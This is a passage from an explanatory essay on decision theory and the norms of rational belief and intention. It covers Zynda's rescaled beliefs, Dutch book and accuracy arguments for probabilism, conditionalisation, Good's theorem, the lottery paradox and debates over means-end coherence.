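Elliott is sympathetic to preference functionalism, but he finds a different fault in the usual argument. Savage's theorem yields probabilities only for sets of states. In the traveller's table, the states are a clear road and a jam. "I will take the taxi" and "I will catch the flight" are not sets of states, because whether they are true depends on what she does. Suppose she is confident to degree 0.9 that she will catch the flight and to degree 0.3 that she will not, which adds up to 1.2. Even if we grant every premise, the argument gives us no reason to object, because it covers only her beliefs about the traffic.

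Some philosophers welcome this limit because they think nobody can have degrees of belief about an act while deciding whether to perform it, a view known as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Elliott finds this implausible. Halfway through deliberating, the traveller might well think she will probably take the taxi.

Jeffrey's theorem does yield probabilities for acts, but usually not unique ones. In the weather example of the previous section, step 3 would imply that the same person was both more and less confident of rain than of sunshine. Elliott concludes that philosophers should develop new theorems designed to describe minds, and points out that there are other arguments for obeying the laws of probability.

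### Zynda's rescaled beliefs

Savage's theorem avoids that contradiction because it allows only one probability function. But it does not rule out belief functions of other kinds, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000. His argument, applied to the traveller, runs as follows:

1. Start with her probabilities, 0.8 for a clear road and 0.2 for a jam.
2. Multiply each by 9 and add 1. Her new degrees of belief are 8.2 for a clear road and 2.8 for a jam. On this scale, a certainty gets 10 and an impossibility gets 1.
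3. The new numbers break the laws of probability. "The road is clear or jammed" is certain and gets 10, but its two parts add up to 11. Dividing everything by 10 would not help, since 0.82 and 0.28 add up to 1.1.
4. Change the rule for combining belief and desire to match. For each state, multiply the degree of belief by the utility of the outcome, then subtract that utility once. Add up the results.
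5. The taxi now scores (8.2 × 100 − 100) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 720. The train scores (8.2 × 75 − 75) + (2.8 × 75 − 75) = 675.

These scores are nine times the expected utilities of 80 and 75. Every other act's score is also nine times its expected utility, so the new rule always ranks acts in the same order as expected utility does. The traveller's preferences therefore fit someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility relative to those beliefs.

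David Christensen tried to replace step 3 with a norm. If you are more confident of one event than of another, you ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg show that this norm does not exclude Zynda's numbers, because those numbers put events in the same order as the probabilities do. It also allows much stranger numbers. For example, replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 gives a clear road 3 and a jam −0.75, but keeps the order the same.

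One reply is that multiplying and adding is simpler than multiplying, subtracting and adding. That gives us a reason to calculate in the usual way, but whether it is evidence about the traveller depends on whether the two descriptions attribute different states of mind to her. Zynda suggested that they might not, if the only real facts about her beliefs are comparisons, such as that she thinks a clear road more likely than a jam. On this view, rational beliefs need only obey laws about comparisons, such as the law that a certainty is at least as likely as anything else.

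Meacham and Weisberg think this view gives up too much, because we could no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another. You would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the gap in your confidence seems to explain the difference in speed.

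*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a way to keep such gaps and still dismiss Zynda's numbers as a change of notation. Suppose two planks are 2 and 3 metres long, and 5 metres end to end. We could record their lengths as 10² and 10³, and multiply instead of adding to get 10⁵. We would still be describing the same lengths, provided we also rewrote every law that mentions length. Similarly, anyone who knows Zynda's scale can subtract 1 from each number and divide by 9 to find that the traveller thinks a clear road four times as likely as a jam.

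This treatment doesn't work for other rival descriptions. Perhaps the traveller is 0.9 confident of a clear road, but caution about risk makes her weigh that possibility as if she were 0.8 confident. The taxi is still worth 80 to her and she makes the same choices, but on the usual reading her state of mind is different, because it includes caution as a separate element. The two accounts of the farmer differ even more, since she thinks a wet summer is more likely than a dry one in only one of them.

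To choose between such accounts, we have to ask what beliefs explain besides choices. Confidence also affects what people say and how long they hesitate. If a description of the traveller explained all this, we would have good reason to think it true, and it might well be the probabilistic one. Meacham and Weisberg favour a modest approach of this kind, on which degrees of belief are theoretical notions that develop from everyday talk of confidence and still need serious work in psychology. On this approach, the traveller's preferences would be one piece of evidence among several.

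### Starting from belief and desire

If beliefs and desires exist independently of preference, we can try to argue directly from them to what someone should prefer, as Easwaran (2014) does in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. He objects that the orthodox view makes maximising expected utility a conceptual necessity rather than a requirement that someone could break. He also doubts that the norms for belief come from belief's role in action, since many philosophers think they come from the aim of believing what is true.

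Easwaran begins with a restricted dominance principle, which covers cases where one act is better than another however things turn out. He then adds conditions under which a person ought to be indifferent between two acts. If she ought to prefer A to B, and to be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C.

A simple version of this method works for the traveller. Divide the possibilities into five equally likely states, with a jam in only one of them:

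| | Clear 1 | Clear 2 | Clear 3 | Clear 4 | Jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Taxi, after transfers | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Train | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Neither the taxi nor the train is better in every state. But suppose she ought to be indifferent when we move some utility from one state to another that is equally likely. Moving 20 from each clear state to the jam gives the taxi a utility of 80 in every state, which is better than the train in every state. So she ought to prefer the taxi, even though we haven't assumed that she should compare averages.

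With suitable assumptions, Easwaran recovers every preference that expected utility theory requires, and some that it does not. The St Petersburg game, for example, pays 1 unit of utility with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A version that paid one unit more in every case would also have infinite expected utility, but it is better by dominance. Easwaran's ordering can also leave two options unranked against each other, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood. He checks at each stage that new assumptions never reverse an earlier verdict.

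The weak point is the assumption of indifference to transfers. A cautious traveller may say that she minds losing 20 in the jam much more than she enjoys an extra 20 on a clear road, even when these numbers measure how strongly she desires each outcome. She can reject this assumption and keep the dominance principle. Easwaran sees it as an advantage of his method that people can replace one assumption without rebuilding the whole theory.

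### Two meanings of "maximise expected utility"

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts two readings of the theory. Most philosophers adopt the mentalistic reading, on which degrees of belief and utilities are psychologically real. Economists typically adopt the behaviouristic reading, on which these quantities merely represent preferences.

The advice to maximise expected utility means different things to mentalists and behaviourists. For a mentalist, it can mean "given what you believe and how much you want each outcome, choose the option with the highest average". Jones disobeys this when he pours away the whisky. For a behaviourist, it can only mean what Buchak calls the wide-scope version, which is to have preferences that maximise the expectation of some utility function. Jones obeys this version because his choices fit the puritan's utilities. The wide-scope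 advice is equivalent to "satisfy the axioms", and someone who violates them can comply by changing any of the conflicting preferences.

Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing people, but that we need the behaviouristic one when we give advice. Thoma disagrees about description and defends the behaviouristic reading even for everyday explanations of choice. The case for using it in advice is easier to see, because a behaviourist who recommends maximising expected utility has to defend only the axioms, while a mentalist must also explain why the utilities in the theorem should match the strengths of a person's desires.

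But the behaviourist's advice gives little guidance. According to Buchak's review of Bermúdez, one objection is that it cannot restrict what people choose in novel situations, since it requires only consistency. Meacham and Weisberg add that if the advice is just to act *as if* one were maximising expected utility, the theorem adds nothing to the argument for it, because that argument began by assuming that preferences should satisfy the axioms. A mentalist can tell the traveller to take the taxi because of what she wants and believes, but the theorem does not provide the argument against her caution that this advice needs.

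## What makes degrees of belief rational

Suppose we know how confident someone is, whether or not we learned it from her preferences. She believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it will not. Something has gone wrong, whatever the forecast. Probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, offers a diagnosis. The laws are:

- Non-negativity: no degree of belief is below 0.
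- Normalisation: the degree of belief in a logical truth is 1.
- Additivity: if two propositions cannot both be true, the degree of belief that one or the other is true is the sum of the degrees of belief in each.

"It will rain or it will not" is a logical truth, so her degree of belief in it should be 1, but her degrees of belief in its two parts add up to 1.2. The laws allow many combinations that do add up to 1, including 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, or even 0.01 for rain and 0.99 for no rain in the middle of a monsoon. Apart from representation theorems, the two main arguments for obeying the laws appeal to the bets she would think fair and to the accuracy of her beliefs.

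### Two bets on the weather

Assume that someone who believes a proposition to degree 0.6 considers 60 a fair price for a bet that returns 100 if the proposition is true. If she believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't, a bookmaker can sell her a bet on each for a total of 120. Only one bet can win, so she gets 100 back and loses 20 whatever the weather. If both degrees were 0.4, the bookmaker could buy the two bets from her for 80, and she would then owe him 100, again losing 20.

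Sets of bets like these are called Dutch books. According to the Dutch book theorem, if someone's betting prices violate the laws of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices on which she loses whatever happens. The proof takes the laws one at a time. If she puts a negative price on a bet, she will pay someone to take it from her, although holding it could never have cost her anything. If she prices a bet on a logical truth at 90, she will sell it for 90 and then be certain to have to pay out 100. Violations of additivity lead to losses like the one in the weather example.

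The argument also needs the converse theorem, that no Dutch book is possible at prices that obey the laws of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955. Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments* that a bad outcome for people who violate the laws is a reason to obey them only if obeying them helps avoid it. For example, people who violate the laws will eventually die, but that is no reason to obey them, because people who obey them die too.

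One objection to the Dutch book argument is that a person need not value two bets together at the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. We could avoid this problem by using utility instead of money for the prizes. But utility is usually defined through a representation theorem, and Hájek points out that anyone who accepts this use of the theorem already has an argument for probabilism.

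She could also refuse to bet, or meet a bookmaker who buys both bets from her at 60 each, giving her a certain profit of 20. Hájek replies to the second point that we should assume people accept bargains as well as fair bets. Someone with degrees of belief of 0.5 and 0.5 would then buy both bets at 40 each and also make a certain profit of 20. So only people who violate the laws are open to sure losses, while everyone is open to sure gains.

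Even so, losing money is a practical misfortune, whereas violating the laws of probability is, according to probabilism, a fault in her beliefs themselves. David Christensen imagines Thought Police who torture anyone whose degrees of belief violate these laws. People would then have an excellent reason to obey, but the threat of torture would not show that anything was wrong with beliefs that violated the laws.

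Brian Skyrms, following Ramsey, replies that the bookmaker only illustrates an inconsistency that exists even if nobody bets. Together, the two bets are certain to pay 100. Our agent values this at 100 when we describe it as a sure thing and at 120 when we describe it as two bets. This answers the objection that she could refuse to bet. It doesn't help against someone who denies that the values of bets must add up, and the conflict is still between her valuations rather than her beliefs.

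The price of 60 is also a problem. At that price, a bet on rain gains her 40 if it rains and loses her 60 if it does not. Weighted by her own degrees of belief, that comes to 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12, so the bet looks bad to her. The gains and losses balance at a price of 50, and if she pays 50 for each bet she loses nothing. Brian Hedden has pointed out that the usual link between belief and betting price already assumes that the degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. This seems the most damaging objection in our example, because her degrees of belief violate that assumption.

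### Closer to the truth in every state

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) argues from accuracy rather than betting. He compares degrees of belief to estimates. If a baseball player gets five hits, an estimate of three was better than an estimate of two, even though both would be equally wrong as guesses. Similarly, a degree of belief is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false.

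A common way to measure inaccuracy is to square each belief's distance from the truth and add up the results:

| Degrees of belief in rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. Degrees of 0.5 and 0.5 would be closer to the truth whether or not it rains, and she can work this out without checking the weather. We can plot her beliefs as the point (0.6, 0.6), with her degree of belief in rain on the horizontal axis and her degree of belief in no rain on the vertical axis. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the beliefs that obey the laws of probability form the straight line between those points. The nearest point on that line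 to her beliefs is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to both ends than her beliefs are.

Joyce proves a general version of this result for any measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions. He shows that if beliefs violate the laws, some alternative obeys them and is more accurate in every possible world. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a similar result for any continuous measure that is proper, meaning that someone who believes a proposition to degree p expects p to have a smaller error than any other number. They also prove the converse, that if beliefs obey the laws, no alternative is more accurate in every possible world. Their proofs assume that the inaccuracy of a set of beliefs is the sum of the errors of the separate beliefs. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, shows how to drop this assumption.

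The argument depends on the choice of measure. Suppose we add up the distances from the truth without squaring them. Beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6 then have a total error of 1 in either state, and so do beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5. With three possibilities, one of which must be true, the result is worse for probabilism. Believing each to degree 1/3 gives an error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while believing each to degree 0 gives an error of 1.

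Joyce excludes plain distance as a measure of inaccuracy by requiring that if two sets of beliefs are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. His reason is that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, objects that this argument is invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains that Joyce's reason supports only the weaker requirement that the halfway set be no less accurate than the other two. Plain distance meets the weaker requirement, but Joyce's proof needs the stronger one.

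A better reason to reject plain distance may be that it isn't proper. Someone who believes in rain to degree 0.6 has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which she could reduce to 0.4 by becoming certain of rain. If she knows only that the chance of rain is 0.6, it would be absurd for her to become certain in order to be more accurate. In 2009 Joyce defended a requirement close to propriety by arguing that any set of beliefs that obeys the laws could be the uniquely rational response to some evidence, such as learning the objective chances. Hájek replied that some propositions, perhaps including those about chances themselves, may not have chances. Critics also ask why the argument should cover only beliefs that obey the laws. If a mischievous god told our agent that 0.6 and 0.6 was the right response to her evidence, a similar argument would apply to those beliefs too.

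Accuracy can also conflict with evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and believes in heads to degree 0.7 and in tails to degree 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports an objection by Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. They argue that, if inaccuracy is measured by squared error, any beliefs that are more accurate than hers however the coin lands must give heads a degree other than 0.7. Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 fit the chance and obey the laws of probability, but if the coin lands tails their error is 0.98 and hers is only 0.65. She should surely move to 0.7 and 0.3, but comparing the errors in each case does not explain why.

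### Changing one's mind

The laws say nothing about how beliefs should change over time. Suppose the traveller, who believes in a jam to degree 0.2, is about to hear a traffic bulletin, and has these degrees of belief:

| | Jam | Clear road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin warns of a jam | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No warning | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If she hears a warning, she should discard the lower row and scale up the upper one until it adds up to 1. Her new degree of belief in a jam is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. If she hears no warning, it is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07. This is conditionalisation. On learning E and nothing more, she adopts as her new degree of belief in X

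P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E).

David Lewis showed that someone with any other policy for responding to evidence is open to a Dutch book spread over time. Suppose the traveller plans to move her degree of belief in a jam only to 0.5 if she hears a warning. Today she thinks 60 is a fair price for a bet that returns 100 if there is a jam, provided she gets her money back if there is no warning. A bookmaker sells her this bet and buys it back for 50 if the warning comes. He also charges her 2.50 for a bet that returns 10 if there is a warning. If the warning comes, she loses 10 on the first bet and gains 7.50 on the second, so she loses 2.50 overall. If it does not, she also loses 2.50, because the first bet is refunded and she loses the second.

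Christensen objects that a bookmaker could exploit a disagreeing husband and wife in much the same way, yet their disagreement is not irrational. He sees no reason why a person's earlier and later opinions must agree either. The objection is weaker when a person plans to update in some other way, because she holds the plan and her present beliefs at the same time.

There is also an accuracy argument for conditionalising. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that, on any proper measure of accuracy, the updating plans with the highest expected accuracy, judged by an agent's present beliefs, are those that conditionalise. Their proof assumes that she will become certain of something true and that she can list in advance the mutually exclusive things she might learn.

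Evidence often leaves some uncertainty about what has been learned. If she half-hears the bulletin through static, she might become 0.8 confident that it was a warning. Under Jeffrey's more general rule, her new degree of belief in a jam is a weighted average of the two results above, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.07, or about 0.49.

### What a traffic report is worth

Without a traffic report, the traveller's best option is the taxi, with an expected utility of 80. Suppose she can get a perfect report for free. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance she will learn that the road is clear, in which case she will take the taxi and get 100, and a 0.2 chance she will learn that there is a jam, in which case she will take the train and get 75. Her expected utility with the report is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 75 = 95.

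The imperfect bulletin in the table also helps. After a warning, the taxi is worth only 40, so she takes the train, which is worth 75. Without a warning, the taxi is worth about 93.3, so she takes it. Her expected utility before listening is 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 93.3, or about 88.75.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Write E₁, …, Eₙ for the things she might learn, and U(A | E) for the expected utility of option A once she has learned E. Then

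P(E₁) × max U(A | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × max U(A | Eₙ) ≥ max U(A),

where each "max" picks the best option. The proof is short. She could always ignore the evidence and take the option that looks best now, and the average value of doing that is its present expected utility. Choosing the best option after each possible report can only match or improve on this. It is a real improvement only if some report would make a different option better. A bulletin that could raise her degree of belief in a jam no higher than 0.24 would be worthless to her, because she would take the taxi anyway.

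The theorem has several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing, in time and worry as well as money.
- She expects to update by conditionalisation on truths that she can list in advance.
- She will maximise expected utility afterwards, with the same options and utilities.
- Getting the evidence does not itself change how likely the states are.

If the last taxi leaves while she is listening, the report may not be worth hearing. If she knows that she panics at any traffic news and will take the train whatever she hears, listening reduces her expected utility from 80 to 75. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow point out that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, as some rivals to expected utility theory allow, may sometimes be required to refuse free evidence.

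### Believing that a ticket will lose

People usually say what they believe without attaching a number. On the threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis, believing something outright means having a high enough degree of belief in it. The threshold can depend on how good it is to be right and how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false one is worth −W, and suspending judgement is worth 0. At degree of belief p, believing has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when p is above W/(R + W). If being wrong is four times as bad as being right is good, the threshold is 0.8.

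People with the same evidence can therefore reasonably differ in what they plainly believe. If two people both have a degree of belief of 0.65 in a claim, the one whose R is 2 and W is 3 should believe it, since her threshold is 0.6. The one whose R is 1 and W is 2 should suspend judgement, since her threshold is about 0.67.

Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so you should believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If you may combine these beliefs, you should believe that all the tickets will lose, although you know that one will win. This is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961.

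One response, Kyburg's own, is to deny that we must believe everything that follows from our beliefs taken together. The values above support this view. With R = 1 and W = 4, believing of each ticket that it will lose yields 99 true beliefs and one false one, for a guaranteed total of 99 − 4 = 95. Suspending judgement about them all yields 0. Inconsistent beliefs can therefore be the best ones to have, even though you know in advance that one is false. But if Kyburg is right, pointing out an inconsistency in someone's beliefs no longer shows that she must give one of them up, and many arguments assume that it does.

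We could instead raise the threshold to 1, but we would then believe very little. Others argue that statistical evidence alone never justifies plain belief, however strong the evidence. On their view, you may believe that your ticket lost after reading the result in a newspaper, even if misprints are more common than winning tickets. They then have to explain why the newspaper report can justify this belief when the odds alone can't.

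Another approach requires a belief to be stable as well as probable. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) develops a theory on which an agent believes whatever follows from her strongest stable proposition. Roughly, a proposition is stable if its probability would stay above the threshold whatever she learned that was consistent with it. In a large, fair lottery, "Ticket 1 will lose" is probable but not stable, because its probability would fall to 0.5 if you learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2. So you don't believe of any ticket that it will lose, and the lottery paradox does not arise. But stability depends on which possibilities we distinguish. If the only possibilities are that ticket 1 wins and that it loses, you cannot learn that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2, and the belief that ticket 1 will lose is stable. It seems odd that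 you could acquire this belief by ignoring the other tickets.

### Truth or success

The arguments from betting and from accuracy suggest different reasons why beliefs should obey any norms. Joyce separates prudential reasons for a belief, which concern its effects on the believer's happiness, from epistemic reasons, which concern how accurately it represents the world. He thinks that obeying the laws of probability is an epistemic requirement, whether it benefits or harms us.

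Pragmatists about belief disagree. Susanna Rinard argues that what makes a belief rational is the same as what makes anything else rational. If carrying an umbrella is rational when it maximises expected value, then believing something is rational when believing it maximises expected value. Suppose a patient's evidence supports an even chance that her operation will succeed, but being confident of success would speed her recovery. On Rinard's view, it may be rational for her to be confident. An opponent will say that she has a good reason to make herself confident, if she can, but that the confidence itself would still be irrational.

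Opponents also argue that nobody can believe something for a reward, so rewards cannot be reasons for belief. Rinard replies that evidence may be needed to produce a belief without being the reason for which someone holds it. This allows for practical reasons for belief, but does not by itself show that they are the ones that matter.

Some of the disagreement disappears if we consider all the decisions that a belief might guide. Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains, its price is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and you buy it if the price is below your degree of belief c. Your average gain is ½ − ½(1 − c)² if it rains and −½c² if it does not. Apart from a constant, both are minus half your squared error. Ben Levinstein, building on work by Mark Schervish, showed that other mixtures of decisions lead to other proper measures. A pragmatist can therefore endorse the same measures as Joyce if she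 counts only the benefits of acting on a belief, not those of merely having it, such as the patient's faster recovery.

Easwaran objects that Joyce's argument does not connect accurate beliefs to action, so it does not explain why anyone should use such beliefs to make choices. Easwaran's own version of decision theory, which starts from beliefs and desires, is meant to supply that link.

Even people who care only about truth have to decide whether to treat accuracy as a goal to pursue like any other. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether a proposition X is true. If you believe X to degree 0.8 and its negation to degree 0.1, he will make X true, and your total squared error will be 0.05. If you have any other beliefs, he will make X false when your degree of belief in it is above 0.5 and true when it is not. The lowest error you can then achieve while obeying the laws of probability is 0.5.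 If accuracy is a goal like any other, you should violate those laws. Jason Konek and Levinstein reply that beliefs should fit the world, whereas actions should change it, so the way a belief would influence the world is no reason to hold it. Rinard's view is incompatible with that distinction because it assesses beliefs and actions in the same way.

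## Taking the means to one's ends, and whether expected utility captures it

Defenders of expected utility theory often present it as a precise version of a requirement everybody accepts, that people should take the means to their ends. Joyce (1999), in *Instrumental Rationality as Expected Utility Maximization*, says that the theory's overarching goal is to provide a general standard for this kind of reasoning. According to Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, the assumption is so entrenched that decision theorists rarely state it or argue for it. Philosophers who study intention have tried to state the everyday requirement without probabilities or utilities, but it is surprisingly hard to state and does not match the theory very well.

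### The missing intention

Suppose the traveller intends to catch a flight at six in the morning. She believes that she will catch it only if she now intends to set an alarm, but she has no intention of setting one. Something is wrong with this combination, whether or not the trip is worth making. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), we can say that a person is means-end incoherent at a given time if, at that time:

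- she intends to do E,
- she believes that she will do E only if she now intends to do M, and
- she does not intend to do M.

The wording is strict because looser versions would count sensible people as incoherent. The person must intend the end, not just want it. Someone can want a BMW without intending to do a job that would pay for one. Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, imagines someone who values world peace but believes the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. This person can give up hope of peace without having to stop valuing it.

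She must also think the means are necessary. A man who intends to go to Alaska and knows he could fly there is not incoherent if he doesn't intend to fly, because he may be planning to go by sea.

Coherence requires an agent to intend a means to her end only if she believes she won't achieve the end without intending the means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she can't do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because she believes she will get the tooth out whether or not she intends to cause it. But she believes she won't get the tooth out unless she intends to use her instruments, so she would be incoherent if she didn't intend to use them.

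Finally, she must think she needs the intention now. A new doctoral student who intends to get her degree knows she will have to submit final paperwork, but she can trust herself to form the intention to submit it when the time comes. Joseph Raz points out that, with all these restrictions, people may rarely have the chance to be incoherent in this way.

### Set the alarm or cancel the trip

Suppose a politician intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. He doesn't intend to kill him, so he is incoherent. Philosophers disagree about which requirement he violates:

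- Narrow scope: if you intend E, and believe that you will do E only if you intend M, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- Wide scope: rationality requires you not to combine intending E, believing that you will do E only if you intend M, and failing to intend M.

If we ought to do what rationality requires, the narrow-scope version implies that the politician ought to intend murder just because he is set on keeping power. The wide-scope version avoids this, because he can also satisfy it by giving up power. In Finlay's example, a man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary but finds he could get one only by stealing it. The reasonable response is to give up on the ring.

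The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes the objection that the wide-scope version treats very different responses alike. The traveller could set the alarm, cancel the trip, or talk herself into believing that she will wake up without an alarm. All three would end her incoherence, but the last seems much less rational. Cancelling the trip may also seem more like escaping the requirement than obeying it. A defender can reply that if the traveller talks herself into the belief, she violates a different norm, which requires her to respect her evidence. The complaint about cancelling seems weaker, since someone who cancels a trip she was never going to wake up for has made her attitudes coherent.

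The wide-scope version has more trouble with a politician who cannot give up either his ambition or his belief. He can be coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take any necessary means to what he ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder after all. Michael Bratman answers that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that part of his life. But the politician may not know that his ambition is fixed. If he deliberates carefully and then decides on the murder, he seems to be governing himself, so Bratman's answer does not cover every case.

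### Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent

We could also deny that the politician has any reason to be coherent, even if rationality requires it. John Broome, a leading defender of the wide-scope version, argued in 1999 that coherence must be more than something we have a reason for, because other considerations can outweigh a reason, but an incoherent person violates some requirement whatever else is at stake. Yet in *Is Rationality Normative?* (2008), Broome looked for an argument that the requirements of rationality give us reasons and found none that satisfied him.

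Niko Kolodny doubts that we have a reason to be coherent. A general disposition towards coherence may be useful, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to be coherent on every occasion. Even that usefulness is doubtful, since people can become coherent by dropping a good intention as easily as by dropping a bad one. A reason for coherence would also have to apply to beliefs and intentions at once, but evidence supports beliefs, while the value of acting supports intentions.

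Kolodny's alternative relies on ordinary reasons. If the traveller isn't going to set the alarm, the evidence suggests that she will miss the flight. Her intention to catch it is then pointless and may waste effort, so she has an ordinary reason to change something. When she notices this, she will form a judgement about what to change, and the pressure she feels to become coherent comes from that judgement.

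This does not explain every case. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes she will succeed only if she intends to poison the office coffee. She knows she should abandon the plan, but instead forms the intention to poison the coffee. She has acted against the reasons and her own judgement, but she still seems to have satisfied some requirement.

Raz's view fits the woman's case better. He thinks coherence is a mark of a well-functioning agent, much as sharp eyesight is a mark of well-functioning eyes. Such capacities are valuable because they usually help us do what we have reason to do, but exercising them on a particular occasion may have no value. On this view, the woman is functioning better as an agent, even though she has no reason to. Critics reply that incoherence, unlike poor eyesight, seems to call for a response.

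Another proposal is that means-end coherence is a kind of coherence among beliefs. If intending to catch the flight involves believing that she will catch it, the traveller believes that she will catch it, that she will catch it only if she intends to set an alarm, and, if she knows her own mind, that she does not intend to set one. These beliefs can't all be true. But people can intend to do things without expecting to do them. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to ride on autopilot and may go straight past. If he isn't confident that he will stop, he lacks the belief that the proposal requires, but he can still be incoherent about the means.

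### Hume, Kant and the authority of the requirement

Many philosophers think that taking the means to one's ends is all there is to practical rationality. They call this view Humean, after David Hume, who wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that nobody would be unreasonable merely for preferring "the destruction of the world to the scratching of my finger". Millgram (1995) notes in *Was Hume a Humean?* that the label is fairly recent. When Aurel Kolnai criticised the same view some years earlier, he attributed it to Aristotle.

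Hume may not have held that reason requires taking the means to one's ends. He thought that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that passions and actions cannot be true or false, so they can't agree or conflict with reason. This argument seems to apply to taking the means as much as to choosing the end. *Hume and instrumental reason* concludes that Hume's arguments rule out all practical reason, though Kieran Setiya has disputed such readings.

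On this sceptical reading, an intention is at fault only if it rests on a false belief, and even then the fault is really in the belief. Two cases suggest this is wrong. Broome imagines a man who knows his hotel is on fire and that the only escape is through an open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He is plainly irrational, yet none of his beliefs is false. By contrast, a driver who intends to get to Memphis and wrongly believes he must stay on a certain highway is coherent if he intends to stay on it.

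Immanuel Kant thought the requirement needed little explanation. Whoever wills an end, he wrote, also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Without that qualification, the principle would imply that nobody can fail to will the means, and it would be pointless to command people to do so. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) develops the idea by arguing that to will an end is to commit yourself to achieving it. The traveller who doesn't set the alarm still has the commitment but fails to live up to it. R. Jay Wallace objects that people can pursue ends in which they see nothing good. A smoker who is disgusted with his habit may still intend to light up, and he would be incoherent if he didn't intend to find the lighter he needs, even though he never endorsed the end.

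Korsgaard adds that someone who always let timidity, idleness or depression derail her would have no will of her own, only a succession of desires. This gives people a reason not to be incoherent all the time, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a single lapse, such as forgetting about one alarm.

Jean Hampton used the requirement to take the means to one's ends against the Humeans. The traveller ought to set the alarm because she intends to catch the flight, but no desire of hers explains why she ought to take the means to her ends in general. She might lack a further desire to take the means to her ends, and having it would not help, because someone who doesn't take the means to her existing ends will not be moved by one more end. Similarly, in a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion, and adding "if the premises are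 true, so is the conclusion" as another premise makes no difference.

If Hampton is right, the Humean already accepts one requirement whose authority does not come from desire, and has no principled reason to reject others, such as moral ones. Korsgaard goes further and argues that even this one requirement could not bind us if every end were optional.

Finlay accepts that desire cannot supply this authority, but concludes that the requirement does not exist. He argues that a genuine command of reason must be possible to violate and so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. If the requirement applies to everything we desire, people can violate it, but the example of the lover of world peace shows that it is unreasonable. If it applies only to ends we are actually pursuing, it is reasonable, but Finlay thinks we cannot violate it, because someone who takes no steps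 towards an end is not pursuing it. On this view, the man on the windowsill no longer intends to live, which is believable. The same kind of claim is less believable about someone who means to see a doctor but, because of depression, keeps failing to ring the surgery.

### From one end to a ranking of everything

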